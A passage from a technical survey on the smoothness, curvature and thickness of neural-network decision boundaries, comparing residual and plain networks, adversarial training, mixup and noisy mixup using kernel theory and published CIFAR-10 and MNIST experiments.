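In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes as they do. Under suitable scaling, both effects disappear as the layers become infinitely wide. If the initial output is zero and training reduces the squared error to zero, the trained function is

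f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, x_i).

The coefficients cᵢ make f fit every training label. The function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each training input, so the kernel's shape determines how the function behaves between the data points. A broad, rounded kernel gives gradual transitions, and a narrow one gives spikes.

Multiplying the kernel by a constant divides the coefficients by the same constant and leaves f unchanged, so the steepness of an untrained network is a poor predictor of its steepness after training. In the standard scaling described below, a plain ReLU layer halves the mean square of the signal passing through it, while a residual block multiplies it by 1 + α²/2. The untrained plain network is therefore flatter than the untrained residual network, but training scales it up until it fits the labels.

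### Residual and plain kernels at equal depth

Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, derived the kernel of a fully connected residual network and compared it with that of a plain network with the same number of nonlinear layers. They also proved that the residual kernel stays constant during gradient descent in the limit of infinite width. The proof assumes an activation whose slope changes gradually. Their simulations used ReLU, which does not meet this condition because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. With five layers, a width of 2,000 and α = 0.1, networks trained from 30 random initialisations still closely matched the kernel's predictions.

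Their first comparison uses upper bounds on the input gradient after training. Weights in very wide networks stay close to their random starting values, so with high probability each rescaled weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 3. Each additional plain layer then multiplies the bound by 3. A residual block contains two such matrices and multiplies it by 1 + 9α. The ratio of the residual bound to the plain one is

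(1 + 9α)^L / 3^(L−1).

With five layers, the ratio is 0.31 at α = 0.1, stays below 1 up to α ≈ 0.16, and reaches about 1,230 at α = 1. Because s is greater than 1 here, a network with a weak residual branch can have a lower upper bound than a plain one. But a lower bound does not prove that the function is less steep. The bound is also a poor predictor at α = 1, where Tirer and colleagues compared the two kernels directly and found the residual one smoother.

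The direct comparison measured second derivatives. Tirer and colleagues took samples of the curve ½cos β + sin 4β at a few points on a circle and calculated the function that each kernel fits through them. They scaled each fitted function to a mean square of 1 and computed

μ = √( Σₖ k⁴ |Fₖ|² ),

where Fₖ is the strength of the wave with k cycles around the circle. This is the root mean square of the second derivative, and for a single wave with k cycles it equals k². The curve they sampled has μ = 14.3, so a much larger value means that the fit has added bends of its own.

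With ReLU, residual networks produced smoother fits than plain networks, and the residual fits became smoother still as α fell from 1 to 0.1. Lowering α further to 0.01 made little difference. Increasing the depth from 5 to 15 layers made the plain fits clearly rougher. It had a moderate effect on the residual fits at α = 1 and almost none at α = 0.1.

Tirer and colleagues also fitted a function on a sphere, using 15-layer kernels and an extension of μ to two dimensions.

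| Samples | Plain | Residual, α = 1 | Residual, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 3 grid | 14,700 | 2,330 | 15.5 |
| 10 × 5 grid | 25,900 | 12,400 | 7,180 |

On the smaller grid, the plain value is about 950 times the residual value at α = 0.1. On the larger grid, it is less than four times the residual value. The plain value is higher in both tests, but the size of the difference depends on the data.

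Residual kernels were slightly more accurate than the plain kernel in a test on handwritten zeros and eights from MNIST. With 50 training images and 15 layers, the plain kernel classified 96.2% of the test images correctly, while the residual kernel classified 96.3% correctly at α = 1 and 97.2% at α = 0.1. The test set had 2,000 images, so the largest difference was 21 images, and the results don't show how much the accuracies would vary with a different choice of training images.

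The advantage also depends on the activation. With erf, a smooth S-shaped function, the two kernels had similar shapes and gave similar fits. Tirer and colleagues concluded that the difference may require an activation with a corner, like ReLU.

### The test outside the kernel regime

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. Tirer and colleagues therefore trained five-layer networks of width 500, using common initialisation schemes and one example per training step. They used stochastic gradient descent in some runs and, in others, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

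At α = 0.1, the residual networks again produced much smoother curves than the plain ones. At α = 1, the two architectures gave similar curves with stochastic gradient descent, but the residual network's curve was smoother with Adam. The residual networks also gave smoother curves in further Adam runs with 20 training points, including some with bias terms and a single number as input.

These tests are good evidence that the effect does not require infinite width. However, they are all regressions on a one-dimensional curve, and none measures a decision boundary. Unlike the tested networks, most image classifiers also use convolutions and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer.

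### Both kernels produce corners

Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* that, at any finite depth, residual and plain ReLU kernels generate the same set of functions on a sphere. In both kernels, the weight on waves of frequency k falls as k^(−d), where d is the number of input features. In this sense, the functions they produce belong to the same smoothness class, which seems at first to contradict the claim that residual kernels are smoother.

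The two results are compatible because the kernels can still prefer different functions within that set. If both inputs have length 1 and are separated by a small angle of t radians, each kernel, scaled to equal 1 when the inputs coincide, is approximately 1 − c|t|. This function has a corner at t = 0, so the fitted function generally has a corner at every training input. The size of the corner depends on c, which equals

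L/(2π) for the plain kernel and (1 + α²L)/(2π(1 + α²)) for the residual kernel.

The table gives c for several depths. The values would differ somewhat for the kernel of Tirer and colleagues, because Belfer and colleagues kept the first and last layers of the residual network fixed during training and scaled ReLU differently.

| Depth L | Plain | Residual, α = 1 | Residual, α = 0.1 | Residual, α = 1/√L |
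|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 16 | 8.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 80 | 1.7 | 0.32 |

At α = 1, the residual kernel becomes spiky with depth about half as fast as the plain one. At α = 0.1, it hardly changes between 5 and 15 layers, the range Tirer and colleagues tested, but it becomes spiky once the depth L is well above 100. The kernel stays broad at every depth only if α shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L.

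The corners also affect how to interpret μ. The second derivative is infinite at a corner, so the exact value of μ would be infinite for both kernels. Tirer and colleagues got finite values because they calculated μ from 4,096 sample points, which leaves out the highest frequencies. On a finer grid, both values would eventually grow with the square root of the number of points. Comparing μ for the two kernels therefore mainly compares the size of their corners. Belfer and colleagues similarly observe that the residual fits are only piecewise smooth, even at small α.

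### Very deep networks

Huang and colleagues studied the two kernels as the width goes to infinity first and then the depth, with α = 1/L for the residual network. As the depth grows, the plain kernel, scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs, approaches ¼ for every pair of different inputs. The residual kernel approaches the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, which still depends on the angle between the inputs.

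Let the training set be two opposite points on the unit sphere, x₁ with label +1 and −x₁ with label −1. In the infinitely deep plain kernel, the coefficients that fit these labels are 4/3 and −4/3. The output at x₁ is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, which matches its label. At every point on the sphere other than x₁ and −x₁, the output is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Because an output of zero is a tie between the classes, the whole sphere except the two training points is decision boundary.

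The limiting residual kernel has a value of 1 for identical points and 0 for opposite ones, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. Writing u for x·x₁, the fitted function is

f(x) = Θ(u) − Θ(−u) = u.

The output therefore falls steadily from 1 at the first point to −1 at the second, and the decision boundary lies halfway between them.

The perfectly straight result comes from a limitation of this kernel. Belfer and colleagues proved that if the network has no bias terms and α shrinks faster than 1/√L but no faster than 1/L, the kernel loses all odd frequencies from 3 upwards as the depth approaches infinity. On a circle, it could not learn a pattern that alternates between the classes three times per turn. Adding bias terms or setting α to exactly 1/√L restores the missing frequencies.

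Huang and colleagues tested the kernels on two pairs of classes: zeros and eights from MNIST, and aeroplanes and ships from CIFAR-10. Every kernel fitted all the training images at every depth from 1 to 2,000. With 200 training images, the plain kernels did little better than random guessing on test images once the depth reached about 1,000. The residual kernels' accuracy barely changed with depth.

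Belfer and colleagues found the same pattern on complete datasets. The UCI figures in the table are averages over 90 small datasets from a public collection.

| Data | Plain, 5 layers | Plain, 100 layers | Residual (α = 1/√L), 5 layers | Residual (α = 1/√L), 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 85.5% | 80.9% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.3% | 48.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| SVHN | 74.4% | 21.1% | 78.4% | 78.1% |

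On the UCI data, the average score of a residual kernel with α fixed at 1 fell from 86.0% to 79.9%, but numerical problems limited this average to 63 datasets.

All three analyses agree that a plain ReLU kernel gets rougher with depth and that a sufficiently weak residual branch prevents this. They give less support to the idea that residual networks are smoother in general. At five layers, the plain and residual kernels are equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and the UCI data, and the residual kernel is clearly ahead only on SVHN. Real residual networks are far more accurate than either kernel, reaching over 94% on CIFAR-10 in the curvature experiments described earlier. They also tend to improve with depth, while the infinitely deep residual kernel is no better than a shallow one. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this gap, and Belfer and colleagues called the NTK only a partial explanation of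 why residual networks succeed.

### Noise stability in trained networks

Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, studied finite convolutional networks in which each residual connection skips a single layer. Each block computes φ(x + Rx), where R contains its weights. A plain layer with weights P = I + R computes the same function, so a plain network of the same size can produce any decision boundary that this kind of residual network can.

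Plain and residual networks train differently. A plain layer starts with small random weights, while a residual layer starts close to the identity. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pulls a plain layer towards zero and a residual layer towards the identity. When Yu and Tomasi matched the starting weights and the penalty, the two kinds of network were equivalent throughout training, but with the usual starting weights they were not. On CIFAR-10, the plain network's error rate was 12.6% with 20 layers and 22.1% with 44, while the residual network's was 11.3% with 20 layers and 11.8% with 44.

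Yu and Tomasi attributed the difference to noise stability, meaning that noise added to a layer's weights changes the network's output less. For a layer with the weights A and the input x, they measured

‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖_F · ‖x‖),

where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A high value means that the layer's response to its real inputs is large compared with its weights. The residual networks scored higher in all but two layers at depths of both 20 and 32.

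This result comes partly from how the score is calculated. For the residual networks, Yu and Tomasi subtracted the identity from A before computing ‖A‖_F, but left it in the numerator. If a layer has 64 channels, its other weights have a norm of 4, and it leaves the length of x unchanged, its score is 1/4. Including the identity's 64 ones raises the norm to about √(64 + 16) = 8.9 and lowers the score to 0.11. Subtracting the identity is reasonable if noise affects only the learned departure from it, but doing so raises the residual score even before training.

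A second measure, applied to full residual networks with two-layer blocks and batch normalisation, concerns the input of a block. It is the ratio of how much the block's Jacobian stretches the actual signal to how much it stretches a typical random vector. For the fifth of nine blocks in a 20-layer network, the average ratio was 0.20 with the residual connection and 0.00000027 for the corresponding plain block. An identity map has a ratio of exactly 1, so the residual connection would be expected to raise the ratio.

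Neither measure is a good indicator of adversarial robustness. One adds noise to the weights rather than the image, and the other uses random noise in a hidden layer, where the noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. A block can greatly amplify noise in that direction even if it doesn't amplify typical noise.

### Flat loss surfaces and pictures of boundaries

A better-known claim about residual networks is that skip connections smooth the loss. Belfer and colleagues credit this finding to Li and colleagues (2018), who plotted how the loss changes as the weights vary. Smoothness of the loss is a different property from smoothness of the decision boundary.

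Yu and Tomasi proved that a network with single-layer skips is equivalent to a plain network, with weights related by P = I + R. The two networks therefore have the same loss surface, except that the weights are shifted by a constant, and neither surface is smoother overall. The residual network starts training at a different point on that surface, and Yu and Tomasi found that the weights of 32-layer networks moved only a short distance from where they began. The argument does not extend to the usual residual blocks with two or more layers, where the skip connection does change the shape of the loss surface.

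Pictures of decision boundaries show the boundary directly, but comparing VGG19, a plain convolutional network, with ResNet18 cannot isolate the effect of residual connections. In their original forms, VGG19 has no batch normalisation and ends in three large fully connected layers, while ResNet18 uses batch normalisation throughout and ends in a single linear layer. Either difference could change the boundary. A fairer test would be to train one architecture with and without residual connections, keeping everything else the same, and to repeat the training from several random starts.

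A two-dimensional slice can also hide curvature in a high-dimensional boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the boundary can bend in 3,071 perpendicular directions at each point, but the slice shows bending along only one. For instance, the surface x₃ = 5x₁² has a curvature of 10 at the origin, the same as a circle of radius 0.1, but it appears as a straight line on the slice where x₁ = 0. A smooth curve in such a picture is therefore weak evidence of a smooth boundary, even if the comparison between architectures is fair.

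### Residual blocks that cannot amplify a change

If the goal is to limit steepness, one can build the limit into the block. Making α small is not enough, because the bound 1 + αs is always greater than 1 unless the branch does nothing. The convex potential layer avoids this by subtracting the branch and using the same weights twice:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀφ(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W and b is a vector of biases. Its Jacobian is

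I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDW.

For ReLU, the diagonal entries of D are 0 or 1, so the eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of the Jacobian then lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is also symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most 1, and the block cannot increase the distance between any two inputs. A stack of 20 such blocks therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, compared with the earlier bound of 3,325.

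LiResNet, another residual architecture for certified robustness, makes the Lipschitz bound easier to calculate. Its residual blocks are linear, with the form x + Wx, and the activations come between them, so the exact Lipschitz constant of a block is the spectral norm of I + W. The usual bound, 1 + ‖W‖, can be far too high. If W = −0.5I, the true constant is 0.5 and the usual bound is 1.5. Over 20 such blocks, ignoring the activations, the true constant is about one millionth and the bound is about 3,325.

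A known Lipschitz constant makes it possible to certify a prediction, which means proving that no perturbation within some radius can change it. The constant does not limit how sharply the boundary bends, however. Take a convex potential layer with two inputs, W = (1, 0) and no bias. It turns (x₁, x₂) into (−|x₁|, x₂). A final linear layer with the weights (1, 1)/√2 then gives the logit gap

F(x) = (x₂ − |x₁|)/√2.

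The Lipschitz constant of F is 1, but the boundary x₂ = |x₁| has a right-angled corner at the origin.

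## What measurements of trained networks show

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary itself in the 3,072-dimensional input space of CIFAR-10, whereas most of the evidence on curvature so far concerns the loss, an idealised kernel or a toy dataset with two features. They compared standard and adversarial training on 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class. Other researchers have measured boundary thickness and the shape of class regions, which extends the evidence to mixup and to networks without skip connections.

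### Finding the boundary in many directions

The search of Paiton and colleagues starts from a test image x and looks for a short perturbation δ that makes a wrong class outscore the correct one. It minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. A binary search sets κ, which balances a high loss against a short perturbation. The search then repeats, with the extra condition that each new perturbation is at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it has 50 directions for the image. The optimiser can miss closer boundary points, so each distance is an upper bound.

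Every perturbed image must also keep its pixels in the legal range. Some earlier studies enforced this by clipping the images afterwards, which can change the right angles between perturbations. For example, the perturbations (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) are perpendicular. If they are applied to two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, clipping the first pixel at 1 turns them into (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2), which meet at about 127 degrees. Paiton and colleagues checked a method of this kind from Tramèr and colleagues (2017) on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of vectors exactly at right angles.

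The 50 directions are only the axes of a subspace, and the boundary could be much farther away in the directions between them. To check this, the researchers drew 100 random directions inside each subspace and found the boundary along each one by binary search. They kept only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which left at least 40% of the directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

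### How far away the boundary is

The table shows how many of the 100 images keep their correct label after a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length along the first or the tenth direction. These values are the published figures divided by each network's overall test accuracy, which the published figures include as a factor.

| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
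|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Measurements show that adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther from the images, although the paper's abstract can be read as claiming the opposite. In the standard network, a perturbation of 0.25 along even the tenth direction changes the prediction for 89 of the 100 images.

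The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, and it was usually similar along random directions between the axes. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away along these directions. Paiton and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they are isolated.

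These results also suggest that the boundary bends around the images in both networks, including the adversarially trained one. In a linear classifier with ten classes, at most nine flat sheets separate the correct class from the others. An exact search without pixel limits would find at most nine directions, because any remaining direction would run parallel to all the sheets. On CIFAR-10, the search found 50 directions for every image. This is not proof, because an imprecise search can find extra directions.

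### How the boundary bends

Curvature requires a description of the boundary as a surface in its own right. The calculation at a boundary point goes as follows:

1. Choose coordinates in which the last axis is at right angles to the boundary.
2. Use the implicit function theorem to write the boundary near the point as a height g above the other n − 1 coordinates.
3. Compute the Hessian of g and reverse its sign. The result is the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the surface turns in each direction.
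4. Find its eigenvalues, which are the n − 1 principal curvatures.

For a circle of radius 1, the height near the top is g(x₁) = √(1 − x₁²). Its second derivative at x₁ = 0 is −1, so the curvature is 1, as expected. Paiton and colleagues measure curvature within a chosen subspace by restricting the shape operator to that subspace.

Two earlier curvature formulas gave wrong results on spheres of radius r in n dimensions, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. The formula of Poole and colleagues (2016) had an average error of exactly 1/(nr) in every test. One extra eigenvalue of zero would produce this error, since the formula uses an n × n matrix for a surface with only n − 1 dimensions. This error hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where an extra zero among 3,072 values changes the mean by 0.03%. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis (2019) does much worse, because it removes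 the gradient direction without first scaling the gradient to length 1. On spheres of radius 1 in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, its average errors were 24, 72 and 150.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based their curvature penalty on the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. This loss can be curved even where the decision boundary is flat, so their results needed a separate test on the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues ran this test on 50 images, following the first ten directions from each. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter both near adversarial examples and on lines between pairs of test images, and the effect was larger close to the images. In the standard network, the mean curvature near the images tended to be negative, meaning the region of the wrong class bulged towards the image on average.

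Curvature was much larger in subspaces made of adversarial directions than in random ones, and the difference between the two kinds of training was also clearer there. Random directions show so little curvature because the expected curvature along a random direction in the surface is the average of all the principal curvatures. If ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 5 and the rest were zero, that average would be about 0.016.

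Part of the flattening may be due to scale. Enlarging a boundary tenfold around an image multiplies its distance from the image by ten and divides its curvature by ten, without changing its shape. If the boundary curves around the image at its nearest point, its radius of curvature there must be at least the distance to the image, or another boundary point would be closer. The curvature can therefore be at most 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1 at a distance of 1. This limit does not apply where the wrong class bulges towards the image. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary would show how much of the change is in shape.

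### Which classes lie nearby

Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes the search reached. In the ResNet-50 networks, they became more varied for eight of the ten original classes. Entropy, the measure of variety, is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and highest if all wrong classes are equally common. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships.

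The result was weaker in a second pair of networks, which used the larger WideResNet-70-16 design. Entropy rose for six of the ten classes, and the average increase was 0.07, compared with 0.18 for ResNet-50. Entropy for cats, which had risen in ResNet-50, fell in the larger design. Paiton and colleagues interpret higher entropy as evidence of a weaker link between closeness to a boundary and similarity of meaning.

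### Architectures with and without skip connections

Paiton and colleagues concluded that the training method affects the decision boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture does. With standard training, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 had similar boundary distances. With adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was farther away, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The curvature comparison between the two architectures used only ten images and eight directions for each.

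Networks trained on MNIST from five random starts gave consistent results, which shows that the measurements are repeatable. However, they do not show the effect of removing residual connections, because both designs have them.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared a plain convolutional network, VGG-19, with ResNet-18, DenseNet and several other architectures. They took the plane through three random CIFAR-10 training images and recorded each network's predictions at 2,500 points on it, then repeated this for a total of 500 planes. Their reproducibility score is the average share of points at which two networks predict the same class.

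All the convolutional networks had very similar class regions, with or without skip connections. A fully connected network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches with simple fully connected layers, differed from the convolutional networks and from each other. Architecture can therefore matter a great deal, but this could not be seen by comparing only two sizes of ResNet.

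Training the same design twice from different random starts gave a score of 83.7% for ResNet-18 and 80.9% for VGG-19. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that skip connections have little effect on the shape of the regions, although they may make them slightly more reproducible. The choice of optimiser made a larger difference for ResNet-18, which scored 79.8% with Adam and 87.2% with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that searches for weights around which the loss stays low.

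The score detects large changes in the regions but is barely affected by curvature. Fine ripples along a boundary move very little area from one class to another, so a rippled boundary and a straight one can score close to 100%. The result is evidence that skip connections do not have a large effect on the layout of the regions, but they could still affect how sharply the edges bend.

In their supplement, Somepalli and colleagues used the same score to compare networks trained with and without mixup, and judged their regions to be almost the same. The scores were 77.4% for ResNet-18 and 80.8% for the transformer. Two standard ResNet-18 networks with different random starts agreed at 83.7% of points, so mixup changed the regions somewhat more than a new random start did. Two standard transformers agreed at only 75.1%, so there is no sign that mixup had an effect beyond chance on the transformer.

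Network width had a more visible effect than skip connections. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths after giving 20% of the training images random labels. In a narrow network just wide enough to fit most of the training data, the decision regions broke into many small fragments. A network twice as wide had fewer fragments and smoother-looking boundaries. A larger network can thus have a simpler boundary than a smaller one of the same design.

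### Boundary thickness in trained networks

Yang and colleagues measured boundary thickness, the distance over which the gap in predicted probability between two classes stays within a chosen range, in ResNet, VGG and DenseNet networks. They drew a line from each of 320 images to an adversarial version of it and evaluated the network at 128 points on each line. On CIFAR-10, mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by standard training with weight decay and then training without weight decay. The mixup networks used a fifth of the weight decay used in standard training, so weight decay cannot explain their thicker boundaries.

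The order stayed the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and for different attack sizes and probability ranges. Boundaries became thinner each time the learning rate dropped tenfold. One likely reason is that smaller steps let the network fit the training labels more closely and with more confidence.

The three training methods ranked in the same order by accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. This held for every architecture tested, including VGG, which has no skip connections, so the pattern does not depend on them. But it does not show that boundary thickness caused the improvement, because rescaling the logits changes thickness without changing any predictions.

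Thickness also tracked robustness among networks that all had adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and varied one setting at a time:

- the learning rate,
- the penalty on the squares of the weights,
- the penalty on their absolute values,
- the number of training passes,
- the size of the square patch that cutout, a form of data augmentation, blanks out of each image.

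Networks with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. The pattern persisted when the researchers shortened training from 400 passes to 120 and lowered the learning rate near the end.

Average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above ε, so exact margins for the test images, in the norm of the attack, would determine it completely. Yang and colleagues could only estimate margins, along the direction of an ℓ2 attack, and an average can hide how many images fall on each side of ε. Their result shows that thickness is a better practical indicator than this estimated average margin, but it does not show that margin is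 unimportant.

### Why perfect mixup would give the thickest boundary

A theorem by Yang and colleagues connects mixup with thickness. Along the line between two examples of opposite classes, the probability gap can take values from −1 to 1. If this range is divided into four windows of equal width, the shares of the line on which the gap falls in each window add up to at most 1, so the smallest share cannot exceed a quarter. A gap that changes linearly falls in each window on exactly a quarter of the line, so it makes the smallest share, the worst-case measure of thickness, as large as possible. The same argument works for any even number of windows greater than two.

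A network with zero mixup loss changes linearly along every such line, so it achieves the optimum. The theorem assumes that such a network exists, which requires what Yang and colleagues call "infinite capacity". The data can also make zero loss impossible, as in the earlier example of three points on a line with the middle one in a different class, where no function fits the labels of all the blends.

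A limited model can fall short, as in the earlier example with two training points. The logistic classifier there minimises the mixup loss at a slope of about 3.54, where the probability gap rises from 0 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.31, or 15.5% of the line instead of 25%. The theorem does not cover this case, and Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether an approximate solution would also maximise thickness.

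A function that zigzags evenly between the two classes does as well as mixup's linear solution, so the linear solution is not the only optimum. The theorem applies to lines between training examples, but the main experiments measured the boundary's thickness towards adversarial examples.

### Noisy mixup

Yang and colleagues developed noisy mixup because of the link with thickness. It also blends training images with random noise. They added an eleventh class, "none", for images of pure noise and replaced training images with noise at a probability of one half. A blend of a cat image and noise is then labelled part cat and part "none". In a control version, they also trained the network on the noise class but never mixed noise with real images.

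The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18. A separate network, ResNet-110, generated the images for the transferred attack.

| Method | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Transferred attack, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Mixup with separate noise class | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% | 25.7% |

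Noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup and did better on every test except unaltered images. Learning the noise class by itself accounts for 3.6 of the 5.1 percentage points gained on corrupted images, but only about a quarter of the gain against PGD at ε = 8/255. Mixing real images with noise therefore helps against attacks, but noisy mixup's 11.7% accuracy against PGD is far below the 40% to 50% that adversarial training usually reaches at this radius.

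On CIFAR-100, the gains in robustness were smaller and the drop in accuracy on unaltered images was larger. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 52.5% on corrupted images and from 0.0% to 1.5% under PGD at ε = 8/255, but fell from 78.3% to 72.2% on unaltered images. With a larger network, ResNet-50, this drop was 3.8 percentage points instead of 6.1.

### Are robust boundaries flatter or more complex?

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, concluded that robust networks learn more complex boundaries than standard ones. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces that make up a boundary, which is a different measure from curvature, or how much the boundary bends at a point. Their conclusion therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter.

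Robustness can require a decision boundary with more straight pieces. Suppose a class A image is at (0, 0.3) and its two nearest neighbours from class B are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). One straight line can separate A from the two B points. But if the prediction must also stay the same under any perturbation of length 0.3, the point (0, 0) has to belong to A. That point lies directly between the two B points, so no single straight line can separate it from both.

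Kienitz and colleagues applied this idea to each training image and each other class. For inputs with d features, they took the d nearest images of the other class and found the blend of those images closest to the original. They called the smallest such distance in the dataset R\*. For CIFAR-10, R\* is 0.578, although the closest two images of different classes are 2.75 apart. If a blend still belongs to the original image's class, a classifier needs an extra piece of boundary to be robust beyond the blend's distance.

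Kienitz and colleagues found 132 blends on CIFAR-10 that were closer to the original image than half the smallest distance between classes. They tested these blends on 13 published robust networks and on networks of the same designs with standard training. In the four pairs they reported in detail, the robust networks gave the blend the same class as the original image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the standard networks. They inferred that the robust networks had bent their boundaries around more of these blends.

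This evidence is indirect. It shows that a boundary must bend at a particular place only if the network also classifies the images in the blend correctly, and it doesn't cover any unnecessary bends that a standard network has elsewhere. The 132 blends were chosen from 450,000 combinations of image and class because they were close to the original images. Robust networks are designed to keep their predictions over short distances, so the result partly restates that they are robust.

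Most of the blends looked like blurred versions of the original image, with no clearly recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues therefore argued that training beyond R\* amounts to adding label noise. Perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can exceed R\*, because changing about 340 input values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.578. When the researchers added a larger set of 26,608 blends to the training data, each labelled as its original image, accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell.

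The two lines of research may cover different situations. Paiton and colleagues used networks with a training radius of 0.5, which must be an ℓ2 radius, since an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 would let an attack turn any image uniformly grey. That radius is just below R\*, so the argument of Kienitz and colleagues does not imply that these networks need a more complex boundary. They could still have one, because smaller perturbations can also make the boundary as a whole more complex.

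One boundary can be flatter than another near every example and still have more pieces overall. Suppose one boundary has a single right-angled fold that passes within 0.1 of an example, and another has 20 folds of 5 degrees each, all at least 1 away from any example. The second has 21 flat pieces and the first only two, but only the first bends close to the data.

Yang and colleagues trained a small network on a toy dataset where the more robust boundary is the one with more pieces. The examples form a chessboard of 81 squares with alternating classes and gaps of 0.6 between neighbouring squares. When the squares had only a tiny offset in a third dimension, the network learned the chessboard pattern, with a robust boundary in the wide gaps. With a larger offset, it switched abruptly to a simpler boundary in the third dimension, which was easier to attack because the classes were much closer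 together there. An ideal chessboard boundary is flat along every gap and bends only at the corners, so it has many pieces but low curvature near the data.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks of Paiton and colleagues had flatter boundaries around most images, and crossing them led to a wider variety of classes. The boundaries could still be reached in 50 perpendicular directions. This suggests a similar structure, with several fairly flat sheets facing different classes. However, the flattening also appeared between pairs of test images, so it is not confined to the area right around each image. Neither research group counted the pieces of a whole boundary, so it is not known whether adversarial training increases their number on real images.

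## What happens when the methods are combined

Mixup acts along the lines between training examples, and adversarial training acts within a small radius of each example. In most experiments, adding mixup to adversarial training recovers much of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images, but adds little or no robust accuracy. Robust accuracy improved more when researchers pasted patches from one image into another instead of averaging the images, and also averaged the network's weights during training.

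### Mixup as adversarial training in random directions

As the earlier derivation of mixup's penalties showed, mixup gives on average the same loss as moving each example part of the way towards another training input while keeping its original label. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, gave this procedure its name and proved the equivalence for any loss that is linear in the label, including cross-entropy. If mixup draws λ from a distribution with density p(λ), the equivalent procedure draws it from

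q(λ) = λ(p(λ) + p(1 − λ)).

When α = 1, p(λ) is 1 everywhere and q(λ) is 2λ. A quarter of the examples then move more than halfway toward the other input but keep their original label.

The equality holds for the loss averaged over λ if each ordered pair of examples is as common as its reverse. It does not hold for each training step. Mixup averages the losses for the two labels, while the directional version uses one label at a time, so mixup's gradients are less noisy.

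The rewriting involves no search for the worst perturbation, because the direction and distance of each move are random. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a step in a uniformly random direction typically changes a linear score by about 1/55 as much as the steepest step of the same ℓ2 length. The directions between images are not uniformly random, but nothing in the method steers them towards the steepest one. Noisy mixup, which also blends images with noise, adds more random directions but no search. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) points out that directional adversarial training misses the small ℓ∞ boxes around the examples, where the attacks take place.

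Archambault and colleagues used the equivalence to design a broader method, untied mixup, which can weight the labels differently from the inputs. With cross-entropy loss, its test error was 4.18% on CIFAR-10 and 21.86% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.17% and 21.94% for ordinary mixup. These experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images and did not test robustness.

### Interpolated adversarial training

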